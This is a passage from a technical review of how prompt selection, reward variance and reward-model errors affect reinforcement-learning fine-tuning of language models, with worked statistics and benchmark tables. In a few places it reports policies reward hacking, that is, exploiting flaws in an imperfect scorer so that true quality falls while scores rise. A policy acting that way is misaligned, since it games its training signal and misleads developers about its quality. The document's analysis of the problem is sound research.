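Nearly equal scores give a small gradient. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to prove that

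$$\|g(x)\| \le \sqrt{\text{Var}(r \mid x)}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\|^2}$$

Cutting the variance to a quarter halves the limit. Like the bound for DPO by Guo and colleagues, this is only an upper limit. Unlike theirs, it doesn't break down at the start of training, because the rewards come from a separate scorer rather than the policy's own implied scores.

A prompt with no reward gradient can still affect the policy, because the KL penalty, and the bonus that some developers add for varied responses, act on every prompt regardless of its scores. Wang and colleagues sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance and found that the part of the gradient due to rewards grew with the variance, while the part due to the penalty and the bonus stayed about the same. Most of the update on low-variance prompts was therefore unrelated to the task. They blame this for a failure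 they call template collapse, in which the policy's reasoning looks varied on any one prompt but is much the same across different prompts. Without the penalty and the bonus, a group of responses with equal scores does no direct harm but wastes the time it took to generate.

### An accurate reward model can teach slowly

Razin and colleagues extend the gradient argument to training time. Let $T$ be the time that training needs to raise the expected reward on some prompt by a fixed amount. They prove that

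$$T \ge C\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x \sim S}\big[\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi_0}(r(x,y))\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the policy at the start of training, $S$ is the set of training prompts, and $C$ depends on the size of the improvement, the KL penalty, the maximum response length and the network. Cutting the average variance to an eighth doubles the minimum time. A small gradient at the start wouldn't be enough to prove this, since the gradient might grow quickly once training begins. The proof therefore shows that the higher derivatives are small too, so the policy can't quickly leave the flat region. The theorem assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps, which real training only approximates.

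The reward in $T$ can be the true quality of the responses, even though training uses the reward model's scores. A reward model that scored four answers 0.500, 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503, in the right order, would be perfectly accurate but give the policy very little to learn from. For a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each response, Razin and colleagues prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long. Training can be fast with a reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly, provided it scores one good response far above the rest.

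They tested this with learned reward models. A large reward model, ArmoRM, served as the ground truth, and they trained five smaller ones on its preferences, varying the share of training responses that came from the policy itself. They made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. After putting all the scores on a common scale, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy on each with RLOO, a method related to GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards.

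| Reward model | Average reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained on none of the policy's responses | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| ArmoRM (the truth) | 0.256 | 100% |
| ArmoRM, compressed | 0.111 | 100% |

True reward rose significantly more slowly with the compressed model than with the less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the imperfect models even raised ArmoRM's score faster than training on the uncompressed ArmoRM itself. That advantage disappeared with longer training, because true reward under an imperfect model levelled off sooner and sometimes fell as a result of reward hacking.

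After one pass, the correlation between a reward model's reward variance and the gain in true reward was 0.83. The average of variance and accuracy was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.94. These correlations come from only a few reward models, one of them built to illustrate the point, but a second experiment with four public reward models also suggests that variance isn't enough by itself. The public model with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own score for every policy, but it was inaccurate, and those gains didn't carry over to true reward.

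The experiments changed the reward model and kept the prompts fixed, while prompt selection does the opposite. The theorem covers both because its average is taken over the training prompts. If half the prompts have no variance, dropping them doubles the average variance and lowers the minimum training time by about 21%, which makes faster training possible but does not guarantee it.

### Pass rates and mixed groups

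With a verifier, the variance follows from the pass rate. A response earns 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Squaring a reward of 0 or 1 doesn't change it, so the average squared reward is also $p$, and the variance is

$$\text{Var}(r \mid x) = p - p^2 = p(1-p)$$

It peaks at 0.25 when $p = 0.5$. A group of $G$ responses gives a reward signal only if it is mixed, with at least one pass and one failure. Subtracting the chance of identical scores, $p^G + (1-p)^G$, from 1 gives the chance of a mixed group:

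$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

| Pass rate | Variance | Chance of a mixed group, 8 responses | Chance of a mixed group, 16 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 0.05 | 0.048 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

At the usual group size of eight, a prompt that the policy solves 5% of the time wastes about two groups out of three. The figures are the same for correspondingly easy prompts, so a prompt that the policy solves 95% of the time wastes the same share.

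When a hard prompt does produce a mixed group, GRPO gives the rare success a lot of weight. If one response in eight passes, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.33, so the success gets an advantage (the adjusted score that GRPO trains on) of 2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If four pass, the advantages are only 1 and −1. Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues (2026), in *Prompts Live on an Arc*, work out the average effect. The expected reward is $p$, so the plain policy gradient is $\nabla p$. With large groups, dividing by the standard deviation changes it to

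$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = 2\,\nabla \arcsin\sqrt{p}$$

Dividing by the standard deviation of the reward multiplies $\nabla p$ by 2 at a pass rate of 0.5 and by 4.6 at 0.05. With groups of eight samples, these factors fall to about 1.9 and 2.5, because groups in which every sample passes or every sample fails contribute no gradient.

The reason for the popular preference for prompts with a pass rate near 0.5 depends on the algorithm. These prompts have the highest reward variance, so they can give the largest gradient when the algorithm doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Dividing mostly removes this benefit, and the main reason to choose these prompts is then that their sampled responses rarely all get the same reward, which would leave the group with no learning signal.

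### Learned rewards and GRPO's scaling

With a learned reward model, a filter that removes only exact ties would keep nearly every prompt, including those whose responses are practically the same. Two prompts from the running example show how GRPO handles such cases.

| Prompt | Scores | After subtracting the mean | After dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (routine) | 0.88, 0.90, 0.90, 0.92 | −0.02, 0, 0, 0.02 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 |
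| B (mixed results) | 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.0 | −0.4, −0.2, 0.2, 0.4 | −1.26, −0.63, 0.63, 1.26 |

Prompt A's four answers are all good and nearly equal, but after dividing by the standard deviation, its best and worst answers affect the policy even more than B's. The squared advantages always add up to the number of responses, which is four for both prompts. The division cancels the factor $\sqrt{\text{Var}(r \mid x)}$ in the gradient bound, so low variance no longer limits the size of the update.

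The division also helps by counteracting the slow learning that Razin and colleagues describe, because compressing every score by the same factor does not change GRPO's advantages. But Razin and colleagues say the implications of their theory apply to GRPO too, so the division may not remove the whole problem.

The drawback is that noise has a larger effect when reward variance is low. Suppose the reward model's scores vary with a standard deviation of about 0.01 for reasons unrelated to quality. That noise accounts for half of A's variance but only a thousandth of B's. Wang and colleagues prove that the minimum error in GRPO's gradient estimate is proportional to the noise variance divided by the reward variance. Other things being equal, the minimum is 500 times higher for A than for B.

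Variance filtering matters more when GRPO is used with learned rewards, because GRPO divides each prompt's rewards by their standard deviation. This gives a low-variance prompt, which would otherwise have little influence, as much weight as any other. Developers can prevent this by removing the prompt or by dropping the division, as a variant called Dr. GRPO does. A filter has to use the raw scores, because every prompt has a variance of 1 after the division. High variance doesn't prove that a prompt is useful, since it can come from noise in the reward model.

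### Filtering after generation

The best-known variance filter is DAPO's dynamic sampling, which was designed for verifiers and replaces every group whose responses all have the same score. Those groups have no reward gradient, so Okonkwo and colleagues show that replacing them changes the size of the update but not its expected direction. The benefit is a full batch of useful groups at every step.

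Filling a batch with mixed groups, which contain both correct and incorrect responses, takes a lot of computation. When Okonkwo and colleagues trained a mathematics model with seven billion parameters, only 41% of the groups generated for dynamic sampling were mixed, so the method needed 2.4 times as many responses as ordinary GRPO for the same number of updates. Training took 41.6 hours instead of 19.8, and the average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 44.1 to 45.7. With a Llama model that failed most of the prompts outright, dynamic sampling needed 3.5 times as many responses.

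Wang and colleagues use a filter that doesn't depend on exact ties. At each step it ranks the prompts by reward variance, $v_{(1)} \ge v_{(2)} \ge \dots$, and keeps the first $k$, where $k$ is the smallest number for which

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} v_{(j)} \;\ge\; \rho \sum_{i} v_i$$

With $\rho = 0.9$, the kept prompts account for at least 90% of the total variance. The four prompts in the running example have variances of 0.1 (B), 0.005 (D), 0.0025 (C) and 0.0002 (A), which add up to 0.1077. B accounts for 93% of this, so the filter keeps only B. With $\rho = 0.95$, it would keep B and D. Multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't change the selection, because it multiplies every variance by 100. The number of prompts kept varies by batch, and in one set of runs it averaged 3.2 out of eight.

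The experiments tested the filter on language models that act as agents in games and puzzles. The rewards came from the rules of each environment, not from a learned reward model. For a model with three billion parameters trained with PPO, the filter raised the best success rate from 12.9% to 28.9% on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and from 67.0% to 77.9% on FrozenLake, a navigation game. It made almost no difference on two mathematics tasks, where success was already above 90%. Across 11 combinations of algorithm, model and type of input, the average over the tasks improved every time, although some individual results got worse.

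The gains only partly support the scaling argument. The average rose by 3.7 points with GRPO and 0.8 with Dr. GRPO, which fits the idea that filtering matters more when the algorithm divides by the standard deviation of rewards in each prompt's group. But it rose by 6.9 points with PPO, which doesn't divide by this standard deviation.

The most direct test of the variance explanation was a reversed filter that kept the prompts with the *lowest* variance. These are the best success rates on Sokoban in that set of experiments:

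| Prompts kept at each step | Success rate |
|---|---|
| All | 17% |
| Half with the highest variance | 44% |
| Half with the lowest variance | 29% |
| Top quarter by variance | 22% |
| Cumulative filter on variance, $\rho = 0.9$ | 38% |
| Filter on total reward instead of variance | 24% |

Selecting high-variance prompts worked clearly better than selecting low-variance ones, and selecting by variance worked better than selecting by total reward, which ranks prompts in the same order as the mean. But the reversed filter, which keeps low-variance prompts, also did much better than no filter, which is hard to explain if those prompts are the problem. The software can remove exact ties before ranking, which might explain this result if the option was on. The unfiltered run may also have been unlucky, since its success rate fell below 1% at some point in training. The table also weakens the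 paper's claim that the cumulative filter is better than keeping a fixed fraction of prompts, although the cumulative filter did better in a separate comparison on four tasks.

The size of the benefit is uncertain too. For the same model and puzzle, different experiments in the paper give success rates of 12.9%, 15.6% and 17% without the filter and 23.6%, 28.9% and 38% with it. The filter consistently improves the success rate, but the gain varies from 8 to 21 percentage points.

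In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained four models, each on one quarter of the prompts as ranked by variance. The models trained on the two higher-variance quarters had success rates of 21.1% and 19.5%, compared with 10.7% and 11.0% for the two lower-variance quarters. The main difference was therefore between prompts with substantial variance and prompts with almost none. Finishing a Sokoban puzzle earns ten points, far more than anything else in the game, so the variance probably depends mostly on whether some attempts finish and others don't. If so, Sokoban's reward is close to pass/fail, even though many scores are possible.

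Dropping whole prompts also worked better than selecting responses within each prompt. Keeping every prompt but only its eight best and eight worst responses gave 16.8%, while the prompt filter gave 23.6%. When a prompt has little real variance, selecting the extremes tends to amplify noise.

The filter can do harm when all the prompts have similar variance, because it discards useful data. Wang and colleagues suggest checking for this by dividing the standard deviation of the variances by their mean. The ratio was above 1.1 in two Sokoban settings where the filter helped and 0.33 in a FrozenLake setting where it lowered performance by five points. Three settings are too few to fix a threshold, but the check needs only one batch. The filter doesn't reduce the number of responses generated, because it needs their scores first, but it shortened each training step by 26–41% by reducing the work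 of updating the policy.

### Predicting useful prompts from past results

To save generation time, a method has to choose prompts before the policy answers them. The simplest approach is to assume that a recently useful prompt is still useful. *Prompt Replay* (Baroian and Berger, 2026) stores every prompt with a pass rate between 0.25 and 0.75 and fills up to three quarters of each batch from this store, taking the prompts closest to 0.5 first. A prompt can be reused only after ten steps, and at most 15 times. The policy generates new responses each time, and the method needs no extra computation.

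On mathematics problems scored by a verifier, replay reduced the number of prompts that the policy failed completely, and accuracy rose faster early in training. It then levelled off, and ordinary training caught up. In two of three experiments, a longer ordinary run levelled off about two percentage points higher. Baroian and Berger think they reused prompts too aggressively. Each experiment was a single run, so the exact differences are uncertain. The speedup depends on generation being the slowest part of training. When they doubled the number of processors generating responses in one experiment, replay no longer made training faster.

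Recorded pass rates go out of date as the policy improves, so a prompt that had a pass rate of 0.5 when last seen is probably easier now. Okonkwo and colleagues found that two earlier predictors meant to choose prompts of medium difficulty instead chose ones with true pass rates of 0.75 to 0.8.

Their own method, ARCUS, corrects for this. It keeps a running estimate of every prompt's pass rate and its uncertainty, and raises all the estimates between visits at a rate learned from repeated prompts. It works on the scale $\psi = \arcsin\sqrt{p}$, the quantity that appeared in GRPO's average update. The error in an observed pass rate depends on $p$, but on this scale its variance is about $1/(4n)$ after $n$ responses for any mixed group. A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements, can therefore handle both easy and hard prompts. Groups with identical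 scores also count as evidence, since eight failures, for example, pull the estimate towards zero.

ARCUS favours prompts that are close to a target pass rate and likely to give a mixed group. The target starts at 0.5 and moves towards harder prompts as long as the expected share of mixed groups stays within three percentage points of the best available. With groups of eight, the target settled at about 0.29. The method draws 25% more prompts than it needs and discards groups whose scores are all identical. Favouring some pass rates over others changes the objective that training optimises.

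| Method (seven-billion-parameter model) | Responses generated | Share of groups that were mixed | Hours | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, random prompts | 0.61 million | 47% | 19.8 | 44.1 |
| Dynamic sampling | 1.48 million | 41% | 41.6 | 45.7 |
| ARCUS, no extra prompts | 0.61 million | 81% | 20.0 | 46.2 |
| ARCUS, 25% extra prompts | 0.77 million | 79% | 24.1 | 46.9 |

ARCUS reached dynamic sampling's final accuracy after 0.45 million responses, 70% fewer than dynamic sampling used. Over the full run, it used 48% fewer responses and reached a higher final score. Its estimates take less than 0.1 seconds per step for a pool of 17,000 prompts. A version that tracked pass rates on a log-odds scale scored almost a point lower because its estimates were overconfident for prompts the policy nearly always solved or nearly always failed.

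### Prompts without a reliable record

Past results are no help with a prompt that the policy has never seen, and are of little use for one that gave identical scores last time. *LEEPS* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) estimates the pass rates of such prompts from those of similar prompts. Before training, the method runs every prompt through the model once, records the internal activations at the final token, and uses them to find each prompt's nearest neighbours. During training, it estimates a prompt's pass rate by averaging its neighbours' latest pass rates, giving closer neighbours more weight.

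LEEPS divides each batch between these uncertain prompts and prompts whose last group was mixed. It adjusts the split so that about 90% of the prompts in the batch should give mixed groups. For example, if 95% of the previously mixed prompts and 70% of the uncertain ones have recently given mixed groups, it gives a fifth of the batch to the uncertain ones. The initial set-up took two to five minutes, and selection added about two seconds per step, or 1–3% of the running time.

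Both parts of LEEPS seem to be necessary. The larger of two models scored 47.5 with the full method, 45.9 with a random choice among the uncertain prompts, and 45.3 with neighbours alone. In the smaller model's run with neighbours alone, the share of groups in which every response passed rose from 6% in the first 50 steps to 22% in the last 50. LEEPS computes the neighbours only once, so they reflect what the model treated as similar before training.

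*Train at the Moving Edge* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces HIVE, which instead checks prompts against the current policy. HIVE first narrows the pool using past rewards and the entropy of past responses. Each consecutive group of identical scores lowers a prompt's reward score, but never below 0.01, so a hard prompt may still be selected later. HIVE then runs the remaining prompts through the current policy, measures how uncertain the policy is about each next token of the prompt itself, and keeps the half with the higher uncertainty.

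This check took 0.82 seconds per step, compared with 147 seconds for generating responses. It's less clear why it works. The theoretical argument assumes that uncertainty about the prompt closely tracks uncertainty about the response, then proves that the two give the same ranking under certain conditions. The experiments are more convincing. When Wu and colleagues replaced the measure with prompt length, the share of rare tokens or other surface features, the average score fell from 48.8 to between 43.6 and 45.1. But the experiments used curated mathematics problems. Garbled prompts are also hard to predict, so the check might well favour them in a raw pool like WildChat.

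### How large the savings are

All four predictors were developed with verifiers. The table compares three of them with dynamic sampling on mathematics benchmarks. Scores are comparable only within a row, because the papers used different benchmarks and training lengths.

| Predictor and policy | Responses (millions) | Responses, dynamic sampling | Average score | Score, dynamic sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
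| HIVE, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 3.9 | 13.1 | 59.7 | 57.8 |
| HIVE, Qwen3-4B | 1.5 | 3.0 | 54.7 | 54.1 |
| HIVE, Llama-3.2-3B | 4.8 | 11.4 | 34.4 | 34.1 |
| LEEPS, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.37 | 0.77 | 47.5 | 45.6 |
| ARCUS, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.77 | 1.48 | 46.9 | 45.7 |
| ARCUS, Qwen3-4B | 0.77 | 1.62 | 49.2 | 48.0 |

The savings in generation are consistently large, from 48% to 70%, but the gains in accuracy are much less certain. HIVE's 1.9-point lead in the first row comes almost entirely from one benchmark, MATH-500, where it scored 93.0 and dynamic sampling scored 82.9. On the other five benchmarks, HIVE averaged 53.1 and dynamic sampling 52.8. With a different set of training prompts, the two methods were level on MATH-500 as well.

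Results for the same method also vary between papers. Liang et al. and Okonkwo et al. trained the same seven-billion-parameter model with the same prompts and batch size. Dynamic sampling beat random prompts by 0.4 points in the LEEPS paper and by 1.6 in the ARCUS paper. The runs differed in length and evaluation, but a one-point lead for a new predictor looks modest next to this 1.2-point difference. Okonkwo et al. averaged three runs per method, which makes their comparison somewhat more reliable.

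The choice of model is a more serious concern. Baroian and Berger trained a Qwen2.5-Math model on the same 32 prompts at every step, and it did as well as or better than the same model trained on all 13,000. Earlier work had found that Qwen2.5 models can improve even with random rewards. If 32 prompts are enough, differences in accuracy on this model are weak evidence of which prompts are worth keeping. All the evidence for LEEPS comes from two Qwen2.5-Math models. HIVE and ARCUS also did well on other models, although ARCUS's lead over dynamic sampling shrank to 0.8 points on Llama.

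### Predictors and learned reward models

Most of these predictors estimate a pass rate, so they don't transfer directly to learned reward models. The pass rate $p$ is enough to calculate the variance of pass/fail rewards, which is $p(1-p)$, but the mean of continuous scores doesn't determine their variance. For example, Prompt B has a mean of 0.60 and a variance of 0.1, but four responses that all scored close to 0.60 could have the same mean and almost no variance.

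HIVE's record of identical scores would also be of little use if scores almost never tied. Okonkwo and colleagues acknowledge that ARCUS would need either a new transformation or a cut-off that turns continuous scores into passes and failures. A cut-off would make the prompt offset matter again, since a prompt with a large negative offset could fail every time, however good its answers were.

The closest thing to a test is a small experiment in which Wu and colleagues trained a model on Sudoku with partial credit for correct cells. HIVE solved 62.7% of the puzzles and used 17% fewer responses than GRESO, the predictor based on past rewards, which solved 61.1%. Each method was run only once, and a program rather than a learned reward model computed the scores. With a learned reward model, a developer could store each prompt's latest reward variance and predict the next one from it, or from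 the variances of similar prompts, as in LEEPS. The predictor's target would be noisy, because a variance estimated from eight responses can change considerably between groups even if the policy stays the same.

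## Selecting on a score that contains errors

A prompt can rank near the top because it is good or because its score is too high. Selecting the top-ranked prompts therefore favors those with inflated scores, even if the scoring errors average out to zero over the whole pool.

### How much of the gain is error

Suppose a prompt's score is its true value plus an independent error:

$$S = T + E, \qquad T \sim N(0,1), \quad E \sim N(0,1)$$

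The scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The top 10% of a normal distribution averages 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, so the kept prompts have a mean score of about 2.48. True value and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average they also contribute equally to a high score. The kept prompts therefore have a mean true value of only about 1.24, and the other half of the apparent gain is error. For other variances,

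$$\mathbb{E}[T \mid S = s] = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2}\; s$$

Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If another scorer with independent errors rated the kept prompts, their mean score would fall from 2.48 to 1.24. The selection still worked, since random prompts would average zero, but a developer who took the scores literally would expect twice the actual benefit. The proportion is the same with a stricter cut-off, as the top 1% of prompts have a mean score of 3.77 and a mean true value of 1.88.

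Low scores, by contrast, tend to be too low. The bottom 10% of prompts have an average score of −2.48 but a true average of −1.24, so the prompts that a "highest mean" rule drops are better than they seem. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) describes the same pattern on language model leaderboards, where scores near the top tend to be too high and scores near the bottom too low.

Some of the error in a prompt's mean reward comes from chance variation in the responses the policy wrote. Sampling more responses reduces this error but not the rest, which comes from errors in how the reward model scores the prompt and its responses.

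Hu and Tang (2026) measured the effect of luck directly in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. They had Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions, four versions at a time, and compared the versions on a few test questions. With 16 questions, only 1–51% of the winner's lead over the average version held up on other questions, depending on the setting. Choosing training prompts is a different task, but the same statistics apply.

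### Errors that differ between kinds of prompt

Scorers are more reliable on some kinds of prompt than on others, and ranking by raw score favours the kinds with the largest errors. Suppose the average error variance is still 1, but half the pool has no error and the other half has an error variance of 2. In the top 10% by score, 79% of the prompts then come from the error-prone half, and the group's mean true value falls from 1.24 to 1.14.

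A developer who knew the error variances could select much better prompts. The formula above gives a factor of 1/3 for the error-prone half. Multiplying those scores by 1/3 before ranking, a correction called shrinkage, reverses the mix, so that 79% of the kept prompts come from the accurate half and the mean true value rises to 1.47. When every prompt has the same error variance, shrinkage lowers the estimated values of the kept prompts but doesn't change the ranking.

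Scoring errors do the most harm when the poorer prompts are also harder to score. Suppose half the pool is clear prompts whose scores average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and half is garbled prompts whose scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 2.

| Minimum score | Share of the pool kept | Garbled share of the kept prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 38% |
| 2 | 16% | 50% |
| 3 | 4.5% | 75% |
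| 4 | 1.2% | 94% |

A lenient threshold removes some garbled prompts, but a strict one does worse than picking at random. This is because the scores of garbled prompts vary more widely, so only garbled prompts reach very high scores.

In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) scored 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model. Correct responses had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect ones often varied more. When they did, picking the highest-scoring response could work well with a few candidates and badly with many.

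It is less clear how often this does harm in practice. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top eighth of responses by score was correct more often than average. The six failures were all in coding. With the worst of these reward models, the highest-scoring of the 32 responses was correct about 17 percentage points less often than a random response. Groups of 32 would rarely reveal a fault confined to the top 1% of scores, so larger groups might show more failures.

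A reward model's accuracy can also vary from prompt to prompt within a single task. In experiments on personalised writing, *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) found that a learned reward correlated negatively with the true reward for a substantial share of queries. For those queries, choosing the best-scoring response makes the result worse.

In these studies, reward models rank responses to the same prompt. Applying the findings to selecting prompts is an extrapolation, but a reward model that misranks coding answers is unlikely to give reliable mean scores or score gaps for coding prompts.

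### Where on the scale a reward model is reliable

A 2024 experiment suggested that reward models are most reliable at the ends of their scale. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*, sampled ten responses to each of 164 coding problems, grouped responses with similar rewards, and checked how many in each group passed the tests. High and low rewards corresponded to consistent pass rates, but moderate rewards did not. The same pattern appeared on two other coding benchmarks and two sets of school mathematics problems.

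One explanation is that obvious errors and standard solutions are easy to judge, while unusual solutions are hard. However, some high and low scores were also wrong. For a problem about converting fractions to decimals, the reward model gave a high score to a program that wrongly combined two correct approaches, and a low score to a correct program that packed several steps into one line.

The researchers used this to filter responses during PPO but kept every prompt. They measured reliability by $R^2$, the share of variation in actual scores that a straight-line prediction from the reward explains.

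| Responses used for training | $R^2$ before training | Problems solved, HumanEval | Problems solved, LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.886 | 80.2% | 29.8% |
| Best only | 0.454 | 75.8% | 16.8% |
| Best and a random other | 0.922 | 82.9% | 33.0% |
| Best and worst | 0.952 | 82.4% | 30.4% |

When all the rewards are high, they differ little, so they can't explain much variation. The low $R^2$ for "best only" therefore doesn't mean that high rewards are unreliable. The $R^2$ values describe averages over groups of responses, which hide much of the error in individual scores. The gains from training are better evidence that using both extremes helps, although each method's result is the best of five passes through the data.

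If the pattern also holds for prompts, a cut-off at the median, as in RIP, would fall where the scores are least informative. Rules based on the best and worst responses would be more reliable. None of these studies tested this.

Newer work casts some doubt on high scores. Gui and colleagues found their only failures in high-scoring code, although Zhang, Shen and colleagues had found high scores trustworthy in that domain. The results may differ because Zhang, Shen and colleagues trained their reward model specifically on coding problems. At ByteDance, many high scores turned out to reflect reward hacking once the policy had trained against the scorer.

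Errors among the highest scores also do the most damage. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty ideally weights each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, so a response's weight grows exponentially with its score $r$. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated how such errors affect training, using artificial reward models with known faults. Reversing the ranking of the best responses made the policy collapse as training moved it further from its starting point. A reward model that ranked only the top 10% correctly came close to the ideal result after moderate training.

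### Noise mistaken for useful variance

Selecting for variance has its own version of the problem. If a scorer's errors are independent of quality, the observed variance is the sum of two parts:

$$\text{Var}(r \mid x) = \text{Var}(\text{true quality} \mid x) + \text{Var}(\text{error} \mid x)$$

Errors no longer average out to zero here, because a variance can't be negative. Every error makes a prompt look more useful.

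| Prompt | True variance | Scorer noise | Observed variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Q | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Prompt Q has three times as much real variation in quality as P, but a "highest variance" rule keeps P. Scoring the same responses again would not expose the mistake, since most reward models give the same text the same score every time. The noise is score differences unrelated to the quality of the responses, such as higher scores for one layout.

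Estimating a prompt's variance from a small group of responses adds random error. Suppose every prompt in a pool had the same variance, with normally distributed scores. If a developer estimated the variances from eight responses per prompt, the 10% of prompts with the highest estimates would appear to have 2.1 times their true variance. With 64 responses per prompt, the factor would be about 1.3.

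Training on the same responses used to select the prompts lets this luck affect the update. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) describes a method that estimates each prompt's pass rate from a small pilot group of responses, keeps prompts in a chosen range, generates more responses, and trains on both groups together. Suppose the policy solves a prompt 5% of the time, and the method keeps the prompt only if at least one of four pilot responses passes. The pilot groups it keeps will have an average pass rate of 27%. Reusing the pilot responses saves computation, and the extra responses reduce the distortion, but the pilot successes are still over-represented.

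GRPO has a related problem, because a correct answer gets a larger advantage when the rest of its group happens to fail. *MaPP* (2026) calls this "composition noise" and argues that it makes estimates of a prompt's usefulness less accurate. Its method replaces the observed advantage with its expected value, given the response's reward and the prompt's estimated difficulty.

### Separating noise from signal in p1

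*p1* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the sampling noise and subtracts it. The method is designed for prompt optimisation, which searches for a better system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question) without changing the model. It selects questions on which good and bad system prompts produce clearly different results.

For one question, let $p_n$ be the true pass rate under system prompt $n$. The researchers try $N$ system prompts, sample $M$ responses under each, and compute the variance of the $N$ observed pass rates. Its expected value is

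$$\Big(1-\frac{1}{N}\Big)\,\frac{\text{mean of } p_n(1-p_n)}{M} \;+\; \text{Var}(p_n)$$

Here $\text{Var}(p_n)$ is the true variance among system prompts. The other term is sampling noise among responses, which is largest when pass rates are near 0.5. Selecting on raw variance therefore favours questions that the model solves about half the time, even when the system prompt makes no difference.

With 16 system prompts and 16 responses to each question under each prompt, sampling noise can make a useless question score higher than an informative one. A question with a pass rate of 0.5 under every system prompt can't help choose between them, but the expected variance of its observed pass rates across prompts is 0.0146. For a question with a pass rate of 0.05 under half the system prompts and 0.15 under the rest, the expected variance is only 0.0076. After p1 subtracts the noise, the expected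 value is zero for the useless question and 0.0025 for the informative one.

The method then trains on the subset of questions with the largest corrected variance. It selected two of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. The resulting system prompt raised a four-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the 2025 competition from 47.0% to 54.0%, while training on all 30 problems gave 47.2%. Another highly ranked pair gave 50.1%, and training on one highly ranked problem alone lowered accuracy to 45.0%.

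Selection lowered scores on IFBench, which tests how well models follow precise instructions. Using all 64 training questions gave a score of 39.5%, compared with 37.4% for 16 selected questions and 35.7% for four. The same system prompts tended to help on most of these questions, so a larger set still gave a clear signal, while the small sets caused overfitting.

The main comparison does not include training on a random pair of AIME problems. Training on two problems also used 16 responses per problem for each system prompt, while training on all 30 used only one, to keep the total similar. Some of the gain could therefore come from concentrating on any two problems. However, in a separate test on ten single problems, those with higher corrected variance showed larger gains in training reward, which supports the selection rule.

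p1 subtracts the variation among responses because it is noise in that setting. This step can't transfer directly to selecting prompts for GRPO, where the policy learns from that variation. The equivalent step would be to subtract the reward model's errors, but p1 offers no way to measure them because all its rewards were 0 or 1, from programs that check the answer.

### One reward model in three roles

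Errors are hardest to detect when one reward model chooses the prompts, trains the policy and judges the result. Suppose it slightly overrates answers with tables. Selecting for high mean reward favours prompts that the policy answers with tables, reinforcement learning makes tables more common, and the final test gives the trained policy a higher score for them. If the score is true quality $t$ plus error $e$, the measured improvement is

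$$\Delta r = \Delta t + \Delta e$$

A test that uses the same reward model that selected the prompts measures only the sum of true quality and that model's error, so the score could rise even if true quality had fallen. Yu and colleagues' validation test for RIP had this weakness, although their benchmarks did not.

No experiment here isolates the effect of reusing a scorer for prompt selection, but closely related evidence comes from models that write training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a student model on each set of answers, then had the same three models judge the students. Their leakage score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. For example, if a student won 64%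 of comparisons under its own teacher and 36% under the other judge, the average would be 50%, and the teacher's rate would exceed it by 28%.

| Pair of teachers and judges | Leakage, Mistral 7B students | Leakage, Qwen 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The bias was large in two pairs and almost absent in the third, so its size is hard to predict. The near-zero result doesn't prove that GPT-4o and Llama judge fairly, because comparing them would not reveal the bias if they share the same preferences.

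Testing on new prompts corrects for luck in the old ones, but not for consistent errors in the scorer. A scorer that overrates tables will overrate them on new prompts too. The effect of luck can be large when there are few questions. When Hu and Tang repeatedly used the same 16 questions to choose between instructions, the final score on those questions was 13 to 20 points above accuracy on new ones. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives a mathematical example of an error that new data doesn't correct. Its model is highly accurate on past data, but the best-looking decision falls in a region with few data points, where the predicted benefit is entirely false. Splitting the data into separate parts for choosing and testing doesn't help in this example.

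### Remedies and the evidence for them

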